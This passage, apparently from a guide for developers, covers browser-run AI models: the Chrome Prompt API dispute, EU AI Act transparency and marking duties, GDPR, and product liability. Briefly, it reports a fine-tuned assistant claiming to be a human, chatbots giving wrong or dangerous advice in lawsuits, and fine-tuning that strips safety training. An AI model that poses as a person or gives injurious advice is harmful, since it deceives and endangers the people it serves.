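Denicola's argument depends on other browsers offering the API. On 30 April, however, Alex Russell, who works on Microsoft's Edge, apologised for missing the approvals and asked Google to consider switching the API off and returning to a trial. He wrote that developers' feedback gave no reason to think an app could rely on a model that might change without notice. Byers refused because the release was already reaching users and Google reserves its kill switch for emergencies. Edge then kept its own trial running but turned the API off by default, which Reilly Grant of the Chrome team warned would guarantee that developers tested only with Chrome.

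There was little evidence about what happens when the model changes. Chrome moved from Gemini Nano 2 to Nano 3 during the trial, but Grant wrote that the trial had too few users to show much, and that they would learn more from a change after launch. Russell saw this as a reason to try the next change before making the API permanent. Russell had the better argument, because problems are harder to fix across thousands of sites than in a trial.

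The API's automated tests check whether the interface behaves correctly, for example whether a reply follows a required format, but not whether two models give equally good answers. Mike Wasserman, also of the Chrome team, ran the tests by hand for the launch version, and 90 of 95 passed. Compression alone can change which requests a model refuses, so the retailer shouldn't assume that two different models will treat a question about bleach the same way. Having the model return only a question type and catalogue numbers would help, but models may still differ in how often they pick the wrong ones.

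### Whose policy applies to a web page?

Google asks developers who use the API to acknowledge its Generative AI Prohibited Uses Policy. Archibald objected that some of the policy's bans, such as the one on misleading content, go beyond the law. It was also unclear whether the visitor, the site or Google would be responsible if a visitor typed something forbidden into a site's assistant. A cautious developer might detect Gemini Nano and limit what visitors could do with it, again requiring separate code for different browsers. According to daily.dev, Mozilla also saw the policy as a worrying precedent. If every browser maker set its own rules, a shop would have to follow all of them to offer one assistant across browsers.

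Denicola agreed with Mozilla. He thought the policy was a poor fit for a web API and that Google was unlikely to be able to enforce it. Oddly, what the retailer may do also depends on which Google model its page uses. If the page downloads Gemma 4, the Apache licence puts no limits on what the model may be used for, but Google's policy applies if the page uses Gemini Nano, even though both models run on the customer's computer.

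Mozilla and Google also disagreed about how many developers want the API. Google had called their response "strongly positive". Archibald replied that the evidence was a few forum posts, a small survey and outdated references. Wasserman pointed to hackathons and two published case studies, and said he couldn't name other partners without their consent. Mozilla proposed experimenting more first, using a browser extension that would have a similar interface and let developers specify the model.

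### What changed after the launch

The people who approve new features for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, met twice to discuss the complaints. On 22 May Byers reported that they saw "significant cause for concern" about whether the API could work consistently across browsers. They asked the team what it could deliver within three to six months on four points:

- a public set of tests, based on realistic uses, for comparing the quality of different models' answers
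- a willingness to change the API, even if some sites broke, where this would help other browsers
- a fully open-source version that performed about as well as Chrome's
- published reports of what went wrong for developers whenever Chrome changed its model

The public tests would be the most useful to a small developer, who could see whether a task works on several models before building on it. They would still provide little information about the retailer's own products.

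The W3C community group that develops the API discussed Mozilla's concerns on 28 May. According to the minutes, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Benjamin VanderSloot suggested that each browser could download one of several different models, so that sites couldn't rely on one model's quirks. Grant liked the idea but wasn't sure how it would work with fully randomised models. He ruled out letting sites choose the model, because a site that could detect which models a computer had might use that to recognise its owner, and because several models would take up even more disk space.

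The group also agreed to test named settings, from "deterministic" to "imaginative", as a replacement for temperature. Each browser would translate the name into suitable numbers for its own model. A shop could then ask for predictable answers without knowing which model the browser used.

On 11 June the group tried to address model neutrality. Grant had proposed that a browser should use either a permissively licensed model or one that the operating system supplies. According to W3C's minutes, the group instead resolved to require a permissively licensed model, which either the browser or the operating system may provide. Apple's system model would qualify under Grant's wording whatever its terms, but under the resolution it would also need a permissive licence. The group left the exact criteria for later, so it is too early to say whether Google's usage policy would meet them. W3C's minutes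 for 20 August show that the group discussed only tool calling and message format when it returned to the Prompt API.

Developers can already use the same interface with their own model, with some limits. Chrome for Developers' *An experimental polyfill for the Prompt API* describes a script that imitates the API in browsers that lack it and can run a model through Transformers.js. The sample code loads the script only if the browser has no Prompt API, so a shop that copied the code would give Chrome users Gemini Nano and everyone else the shop's own model, and would need to test both. The script doesn't support structured output with Transformers.js, so the shop couldn't use it to restrict the model to valid catalogue numbers.

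### The Web Models API

Unlike Google's approach, the Web Models API lets the site choose the model by its ID. The site can request a model only after an action by the user, such as a click. The browser then asks the user for permission, which covers only that site and that model. The user can withdraw it later. If the user refuses or the device can't run the model, the page has to fall back on something else.

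According to the Web Models API site, an ID fixes the weights, tokenizer and default settings, and any changed release gets a new ID. This would partly answer Archibald's complaint, since a prompt tuned to a model would always run on that model. But it wouldn't help model neutrality if most sites requested the same model, because a small browser that couldn't offer that model would fail on those sites.

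Grant's objection about tracking also applies to the proposal. If a page could secretly check whether each of ten models was installed, it could see any of 1,024 patterns, and the rarer ones would help identify a person. Asking permission for each model makes such a check slow and obvious, but it may not remove the risk completely, because a model that starts immediately after the user agrees was probably already on the computer. Chrome is unlikely to adopt the proposal soon, because its team called site-chosen models a "non-starter" four months before the proposal appeared.

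For developers who use an unmodified open model, tests on a named release would remain valid until they chose to move to a new one, and many sites could share one download. But a faulty release would also stay in use until each developer moved. Someone would need the power to retire it, and the proposal does not specify how retirement would work.

A retailer with a fine-tuned model would gain much less. If a shared catalogue accepted its model, the browser would handle storage and permission, but no other site would use the file, so customers would save no space. A customer of five shops, each with its own 1.1 GB model, would still store 5.5 GB. Customers could still copy the weights from their computers, and the retailer would still have to test the model and correct its mistakes.

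If the catalogue listed only general models, the retailer would have a fixed base but would have to give up its fine-tuning and rely on instructions. The proposal's examples include a model ID and prompts, but no adapter. Letting small developers add an adapter would help them far more than listing their models in the catalogue. With a shared 1.1 GB base and a 30 MB adapter for each shop, the same five assistants would need 1.25 GB.

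## What AI and data-protection law requires of the developer

A model's licence binds the retailer only if it uses that model, and a store's rules only if it uses that store, but public law applies to the finished assistant either way. In Europe the main law is the AI Act of 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July and postponed the heaviest duties, but most of the duties that concern a small shop already apply.

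| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people they are dealing with an AI, and marking generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking for systems already on the market before August, and new bans on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without consent |
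| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products |

### Who counts as the provider

The AI Act treats models and systems differently. The retailer's GGUF file is a model. It becomes part of an AI system when combined with a chat box, instructions and the code that runs them, and most of the retailer's duties apply to the system.

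A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a company that becomes the provider of a new system by modifying an existing generative system with new training data and then offering it under its own name. A retailer that builds its own assistant around a fine-tuned model is in much the same position.

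It makes no difference whose processor runs the model. A customer who asks the shop's assistant about limescale at home isn't a deployer, because the Act exempts purely personal use, but a cleaning firm whose staff use the assistant at work would be one. The European Commission explains that the exemption for personal use doesn't cover the provider. If someone makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card, for example, the software's provider must still ensure that the software marks the picture.

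The retailer may be a deployer as well, since authority over a system doesn't require technical control of it. This would add few duties for a cleaning shop, because the deployer's transparency duties concern emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest.

A developer who only uploads fine-tuned weights under an open-source licence has no transparency duties, because the European Commission treats the weights as a component. The duties do apply to a chat page, even a free and open-source one, because it is a complete system. A shop outside the EU is covered if it offers the assistant to customers in the EU, but probably not if a visitor from France happens to find the page.

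### When fine-tuning makes a new model

The base-model maker has duties of its own, such as documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The retailer would share them only if its fine-tuning were large enough to count as making a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to determine this.

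The first step is to check whether the base model is a general-purpose model at all. The European Commission counts a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to improve it. For a model with two billion weights and ten trillion training tokens, this gives

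6 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²³

so the retailer's base model is just over the line. Size alone doesn't settle the matter. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on about 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ operations. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B is larger but saw at most about nine trillion tokens, which comes to 0.7 × 10²³.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the retailer's base model, a third is 4 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning on 20 million tokens takes

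6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷

or about 167,000 times less. The retailer would need 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At 400 tokens each, that is more than eight billion customer letters.

Some base-model makers don't publish their training compute. If the retailer can't know or estimate the figure, it can use a third of the general 10²³ criterion under the guidelines, or about 3.3 × 10²². Using this substitute makes no practical difference here.

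The one-third figure is only indicative. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a poor measure of lost safety, because a short fine-tuning run like Guo and colleagues' can undo much of a model's safety training while staying far below the threshold.

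Even a developer who crosses the threshold doesn't have to document the whole model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the duties cover only the modification, so the developer would mainly describe its own training and data.

When a company builds a system on another company's model, the model's maker normally keeps the legal duties for the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an exception for models whose makers explicitly exclude the EU market. A company that brings such a model into the EU can become its provider, even if it did none of the training.

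### Telling customers they are talking to an AI

Since August 2026 the retailer has had to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the July amendment didn't postpone this duty. The duty doesn't apply where the AI is obvious, but the European Commission reads this exception narrowly and says that helpdesk chatbots, for example, don't qualify.

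A line such as "You are chatting with an AI system" beside the text box would usually be enough, provided customers see it before their first message and people with disabilities can read it. Calling the helper an "assistant" isn't enough, and neither is a notice in the terms and conditions or a general statement that the website uses AI. The line should be part of the saved page so that it also appears offline.

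The system's replies must also correctly identify it as an AI when a customer asks what it is. After fine-tuning, the model may claim to be a person, because the retailer's staff wrote the replies in the training data, including sentences like "I use this one in my own bathroom." The page can detect questions such as "Are you a robot?" and show a fixed answer, but the retailer should also search the model's test replies for invented human experiences.

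In riskier settings, such as health advice, the European Commission expects reminders during the conversation. The page already shows a fixed emergency message if a customer says she has breathed in fumes, and that message could also state that no person is reading the chat.

### Marking what the model writes

The provider must also mark generated text in a machine-readable form and offer a way to detect the mark. The European Union gave systems already on the market before August 2026 until 2 December that year to comply, so the duty now applies regardless of launch date.

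Much of the shop's output falls outside it. The chemist's warnings are human-written text that the page reproduces. When the model returns a question type and catalogue numbers, only the page's code reads them, and the guidelines also exclude very short outputs and JSON. The short replies about single products are different because the model writes them and customers read them.

One way to mark text is a statistical watermark. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the runtime makes tokens from one half slightly more likely. Ordinary text takes about half its tokens from the favoured half, while marked text takes more. If g of a reply's T tokens come from that half, the detector calculates

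z = (2g − T)/√T

and a high z suggests that the model wrote the text. Suppose 70% of the tokens are favoured. A 300-token reply then has a z of 6.9, which unmarked text would reach by chance less than once in 100 billion times. A 60-token reply has a z of 3.1, which about one unmarked text in 750 would match. Short replies are easier to check for dangerous advice before the customer sees them, but harder to mark reliably.

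Running the model locally makes it harder to mark its output. A visitor can find the key in the page and forge the mark, or delete the code that adds it. Signed metadata has the same weakness if the page signs it, and it is lost when someone copies plain text into an e-mail.

The European Commission lets a provider rely on a mark built in by the base-model maker, but the provider remains responsible for showing that it works. Fine-tuning or quantization could weaken the mark, so the retailer would have to test it in the final build.

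The Act requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible, and the provider may take costs into account. But the Commission judges feasibility by the technology available, not by a particular provider's skills. The Act also exempts content that people consume immediately without storing it, such as speech in a video game, if marking isn't feasible. The retailer shouldn't count on this exception, because customers can easily copy a chat reply.

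Signing a voluntary code of practice is a more predictable route to compliance. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted the code as adequate for showing compliance. Signatories combine several kinds of mark, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Developers who don't sign should compare their own measures with the code's and explain the differences. It is still unclear how well any marking method must work on short text from a model the user controls. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

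A breach of either transparency duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### Banned and high-risk uses

Since 2 December, a new ban has affected developers who ship image generators. A provider may not offer a system that makes realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban applies either if this is the system's purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A parallel ban covers sexual images of children.

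A filter in a web page looks weak under this test because a user can easily remove it. The European Union lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and accepts that which corrections are reasonable depends on how the provider released the system, including as open source. An image model that never learned to produce nudity is therefore a safer choice for local use than one that can produce it but has a filter. These bans don't cover the shop's text assistant.

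It is probably not high-risk either. The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it has one of the listed uses, such as selecting job applicants or judging creditworthiness, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need outside assessment. General shopping advice isn't a listed use and descaler isn't one of those products, even though advice about bleach can injure someone.

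The retailer's legal duties would change if it fine-tuned the same base model to rank job applicants and let its managers run it in their browsers. From December 2027 it would need a risk-management process, controls on its training data, technical documentation, human oversight, and tests of accuracy and security. It would also have to complete a conformity assessment, register the system, monitor it after release and report serious incidents.

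The system would also have to record events automatically, and an employer must normally keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An offline tool could store these logs on the manager's laptop, but browsers sometimes delete stored files, so a managed company computer or a server would be safer.

The retailer would also need a written agreement with the base-model maker about the information and help the maker must provide. The European Union exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools from this rule, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A small company that only downloaded the model may find it hard to get such an agreement.

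Someone else could also turn the retailer's assistant into a high-risk system and become its provider. The retailer would then have to help the new provider with documents and technical access, unless it had already stated clearly that nobody should put the assistant to a high-risk use, for which one sentence in the terms of use is enough.

### What American state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models, but the laws don't cover almost all developers who ship small models. California's law, SB 53, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The retailer's finished model took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 830 times fewer. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

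New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A supermarket chain might have enough revenue to meet the threshold, but it wouldn't normally have trained a frontier model.

Laws about chatbots and sales are more likely to apply to the retailer. Maine forbids businesses from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer believe it is human, unless they clearly disclose that it isn't. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose this when a customer clearly asks. Utah also doesn't allow a business to defend itself by saying that the AI made an unlawful statement. California bans using a bot to deceive people into buying something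 by hiding that it is artificial. These rules apply wherever the model runs, and the label that the EU requires would largely satisfy them.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, goes further but excludes bots used only for customer service. It would apply to a developer who ships a local "friend" that remembers the user and keeps up a relationship. The law requires extra protection for minors and a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year how many times it referred users to crisis services. A developer can't report that number if the app sends nothing back, so they would need to collect at least a count from each device.

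Federal consumer law has no compute threshold. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. If the retailer advertises that chats never leave the device, but the page sends flagged replies to a server, the claim is deceptive even if the server deletes them an hour later. The retailer would also need evidence from the build that customers receive to support a claim that the assistant is "safe".

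### Conversations that stay on the device

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act, and the EU did not change the GDPR when it amended the Act. Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process personal data. A customer who types about her own kitchen is exempt because this is a household activity, but companies that provide the means for processing personal data in such activities are not exempt.

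It is less certain whether the retailer is the controller of a conversation it never receives. The retailer chose the assistant's purpose and wrote the code that handles the text. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took on door-to-door visits, the Court of Justice held that a controller doesn't need access to the data. But the religious community organised those visits for its own ends, whereas the retailer's page processes a question only to answer the customer. If the page doesn't keep the text afterwards, the retailer has a good argument that it isn't the controller. The argument is much weaker if the page uses the conversation to choose advertisements, even when all the processing is local.

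In its guidelines on connected cars, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, favoured processing data inside the car but still expected manufacturers to design for security and privacy. The retailer would do well to follow the same approach and keep conversations only as long as the customer needs them.

Some personal data reaches the retailer in any case. Each download and update check reveals the device's IP address, which is usually personal data. If the page fetches the model from another company's server, that company receives the address too. In 2022 a Munich court awarded a visitor €100 because a website had passed his IP address to Google by loading a font from its servers. Hosting the model on the retailer's own server avoids this disclosure.

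### When reports come back

When a customer presses the report button, the retailer receives her words and is clearly the controller. It needs a legal basis for using them and must explain how it will use the report and how long it will keep it. The retailer must also protect the report and respond if she asks to see or delete it. If another company stores the reports, the retailer needs a data-processing contract with that company.

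A report about bleach may include symptoms such as asthma, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. The page already shows the customer the text before she sends it. The safest course is to let her delete parts of it as well, and to ask for her explicit consent to send the rest, for which a pre-ticked box wouldn't count.

Adding noise to statistics reduces the privacy risk, but the data may still fall under the GDPR. Suppose the guard has flagged a reply on 4% of devices. With the coin-toss method, a "yes" from one device raises the chance that it had a flagged reply from 4% to 11%. This is weak evidence, but the retailer could still link it to a person if it stored the answer with their network address. The retailer should therefore separate answers from addresses on arrival and keep only the totals.

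### Personal data inside the weights

The retailer needs a legal basis for training on customer letters, even if nobody can later extract them from the model. The customers wrote to get help with a product, so the retailer must consider whether they would reasonably expect this new use. It must also remove unnecessary personal details before training begins.

The finished weights raise a separate question. In 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights contain only relations between fragments of text. In December of that year the EDPB rejected this as a general rule. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant:

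- that someone could extract data about the people in the training set from the model itself
- that someone could obtain such data through questions, even by accident

Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer who ships the weights therefore has a harder case to make than one who keeps them on a server, because strangers can examine the file for years, with tools that don't exist yet. The test with planted letters can support the retailer's case but can't prove it.

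A later judgment may help some developers. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal for every recipient, because that depends on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying someone. The judgment may be less help to a shop that gives its weights to the public, since one visitor may recognise her neighbour in a description of an unusual injury.

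California's position is similar to the EDPB's. Since 2025, its privacy act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The act mainly covers larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $26 million.

If the shop's weights do contain personal data, every download passes that data to a stranger, and the shop would need to justify this. If a customer asked for her data to be deleted, retraining without her letter wouldn't change the copies people had already saved. For a small shop, rewriting the letters before training is far easier than justifying the release of the weights afterwards.

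Under the EDPB's opinion, a company that uses someone else's model, as the retailer does, should also make an appropriate check of whether the model's maker trained it unlawfully. Even a small company can manage this check, which means looking at the maker's documents and at any court or regulator's decisions against the maker.

The EU's proposed second Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process. Developers should work from the existing text until an amendment takes effect.

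### Does saving the model need consent?

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get a user's informed consent before storing information on their device or reading information already there, whether or not the information is personal. The main exception is storage that is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. This provision is known as the cookie rule, but it also applies to a 1.1 GB model, because the EDPB's 2024 guidelines on its scope set no upper limit on the amount of data.

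If the page starts downloading the model as soon as a visitor arrives, the retailer needs her consent, because she came to look at products and hasn't asked for an assistant. If she instead presses a button labelled "Start the offline assistant (1.1 GB download)", she has asked for a service that can't run without the file, and the retailer can reasonably rely on the exception. A button labelled only "Help me choose" is a weaker basis, for the same reason that a click in Chrome doesn't show informed agreement to a 4 GB download.

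Keeping the file after the visit is harder to justify as strictly necessary, because the page could download it again. The retailer should ask separately, for example with a box that reads "Keep the assistant on this device for next time", and offer a way to delete the file. The same rule applies when the page reads information from the device. Checking the build number to replace a dangerous model is easy to defend as necessary for a service the customer still uses, but collecting details of her graphics chip for market research needs her consent.

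## Who is liable when the output causes harm

Suppose a customer follows build 6's advice, uses the descaler straight after the loo tablets, and spends two nights in hospital. A regulator could fine the retailer if the page never told her she was talking to an AI, but she would get none of that money. In the United States, a state can also sue. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports one such case, brought under consumer protection law. The customer normally has to bring her own claim to recover lost wages and medical costs.

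To claim in negligence, she would have to show that the retailer failed to take reasonable care and that this injured her. In product liability, she would have to show that a defective product injured her, and the retailer may have to pay even if it was careful. A contract claim depends on what the retailer promised her.

Contract law is most useful when she has lost only money. If she tells the assistant which coffee machine she owns and it recommends a descaler that doesn't suit the machine, EU sales law may entitle her to a replacement or a refund. She would have to show that the shop had accepted the purpose she described, but a "yes" from the shop's assistant would probably be enough.

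Negligence can cover financial loss too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, because its website chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but they would probably also reject that argument from a shop that blamed its assistant.

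### When software is a product

The biggest change is in product liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products, including software, that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It applies whether the software is free or paid, and whether it runs on a server or the customer's laptop. The retailer counts as the manufacturer because it develops the assistant and offers it under its own name. The directive has no general exemption for small companies.

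The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim, so if the assistant wrongly says that a bathroom spray is safe on marble, a homeowner could claim for her ruined worktop but a hotel company couldn't. The directive doesn't cover financial loss alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand must pay for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

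Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and many are late. With less than four months until the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a customer generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

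The old rules still apply to products on the market before 9 December. Jones Day (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date could bring an older product under the new rules. The directive supports this for substantial modifications but not for every small update. A retailer that keeps retraining its model shouldn't rely on the assistant's original launch date to stay under the old rules.

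### Is a wrong answer a defect?

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. But the directive's recitals, its opening explanatory notes, exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from what counts as a product.

The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021, under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

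The retailer could argue that its assistant's reply is also just information. The customer could answer that the software produced the reply in response to her question, so it wasn't a fixed text. The recitals also name AI systems as products, and make a manufacturer responsible for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The customer's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a law written partly with AI in mind would not cover most chatbots, but this is an inference until a court decides.

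The chemist's table of warnings is closer to the newspaper column, since a person wrote it and the page only displays it. A customer injured by a mistake in the table might therefore have to sue for negligence.

### Components, modifications and updates

The base model is a component of the assistant, so if a defect in the model makes the assistant defective, the customer can claim from the retailer, the base-model maker or both. If a court holds both companies liable and awards her €40,000, she can collect the whole sum from the retailer, which can then try to recover a share from the maker under national law.

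The maker may have a defence, because a component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, such as a page that presents a general model as an expert on chemicals. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university's model under Apache 2.0 would probably qualify. Google's Gemma 4 is a harder case because Google charges nothing for the weights but may win other business by releasing them. The limits on use in the Llama 3.2 licence also fit poorly with the recitals, which describe open-source licences as allowing anyone to run and change the software.

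If the exemption protects the base-model maker, the retailer is still liable for defects in the base model, because it put the model into a commercial product.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee
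- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk

Fine-tuning a general model to advise on chemicals could well increase the risk. Whether it meets the first condition is debatable, because makers of open models expect developers to fine-tune them. The retailer is the assistant's manufacturer either way, so the test matters more to a business that only fine-tunes models and sells the weights.

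Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. This defence doesn't cover defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates that are still within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The retailer can do so because its page can replace build 6. This directive does not require updates, but a manufacturer may be liable if the lack of one makes its product unsafe.

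### Proving the claim

The customer must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the retailer to disclose relevant evidence, which can include documents that the retailer has to compile for the case. If the retailer fails to do so, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. A missing AI label probably wouldn't qualify, because the labeling rule isn't meant to prevent chlorine gas injuries. But the recitals mention products that lack a legally required log, so this presumption is a greater risk for a company shipping the high-risk hiring tool than for the shop.

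A court can presume a defect or a causal link if the customer shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The recitals list machine learning as one example of such complexity, and the customer doesn't have to explain how the model works. The retailer can challenge any of these presumptions with its own evidence. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants there. Faegre Drinker reports that a business group has asked the European Commission to clarify the presumptions.

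With a local model, the customer may have the best evidence. If her browser saved the conversation, the retailer can ask the court to order her to disclose it. If nobody saved it, she can describe what happened, and an expert can ask build 6 the same question. Because every customer received the same file, one successful claim could help others. The recitals allow a court to find a product defective if it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective. It is uncertain how courts will apply this to copies of a model running on different devices.

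The retailer can't use its terms and conditions to exclude this liability. A court considers warnings when it assesses a product's safety, but a warning alone can't make a defective product safe. A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" therefore can't replace the chemist's table.

### What American courts have decided

The best-known American ruling on chatbots and product liability is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. The defendants, who included Google, argued mainly that the app wasn't a product and that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred her claims.

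In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Futurism reports that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

This was an early ruling, so Judge Conway had to assume that the facts Garcia alleged were true. Conway only declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage and let the claims against Google proceed. Mealey's' *Judge* (2025) overstates this by summarising it as a decision that chatbot output isn't protected speech and that Google is liable. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

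The claims against Google matter to base-model makers. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* lists among the main questions whether a developer can be liable as a component maker when its language model becomes part of a larger system. But Garcia alleged that Google had much closer ties to the app than a base-model maker has to the shop. The app's founders had worked at Google, the underlying model may have begun there, and Google supplied computing services. A company that only publishes weights would have a better defence.

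The line between design and ideas resembles the European one between software and information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, because the ideas in a book aren't a product. An American customer of the shop should therefore focus on the assistant's design, for example by arguing that the page should have recognised everyday product names and blocked any unchecked reply about mixing products.

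A couple sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence (*Raine v. OpenAI*). OpenAI denies responsibility. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 more complaints from two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Many of the private cases in California are now part of one coordinated proceeding.

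Some newer complaints are closer to the shop's problem, though their allegations are unproven. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the epilepsy medicine that was keeping their daughter alive.

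Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places *Garcia* in a wider trend of courts judging social media and AI by their design instead of dismissing claims because the defendant offers a service. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, cautions that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope. Both may be right, because surviving a motion to dismiss is much easier than proving that a chatbot caused an injury.

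### American defences, and the effect of running locally

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. It would probably protect the retailer if the retailer displayed a customer's dangerous review. The assistant's own replies are different because anyone who helps create or develop information also counts as its provider, and the retailer trained the model that writes them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a nonbinding remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. A reply that repeats a customer's review word for word would be harder to classify.

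Disclaimers can help a defendant. In the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had reason to doubt the answer. But American courts are generally reluctant to let sellers disclaim liability for physical injuries from defective consumer products, and terms of use may not bind a visitor who never accepted them.

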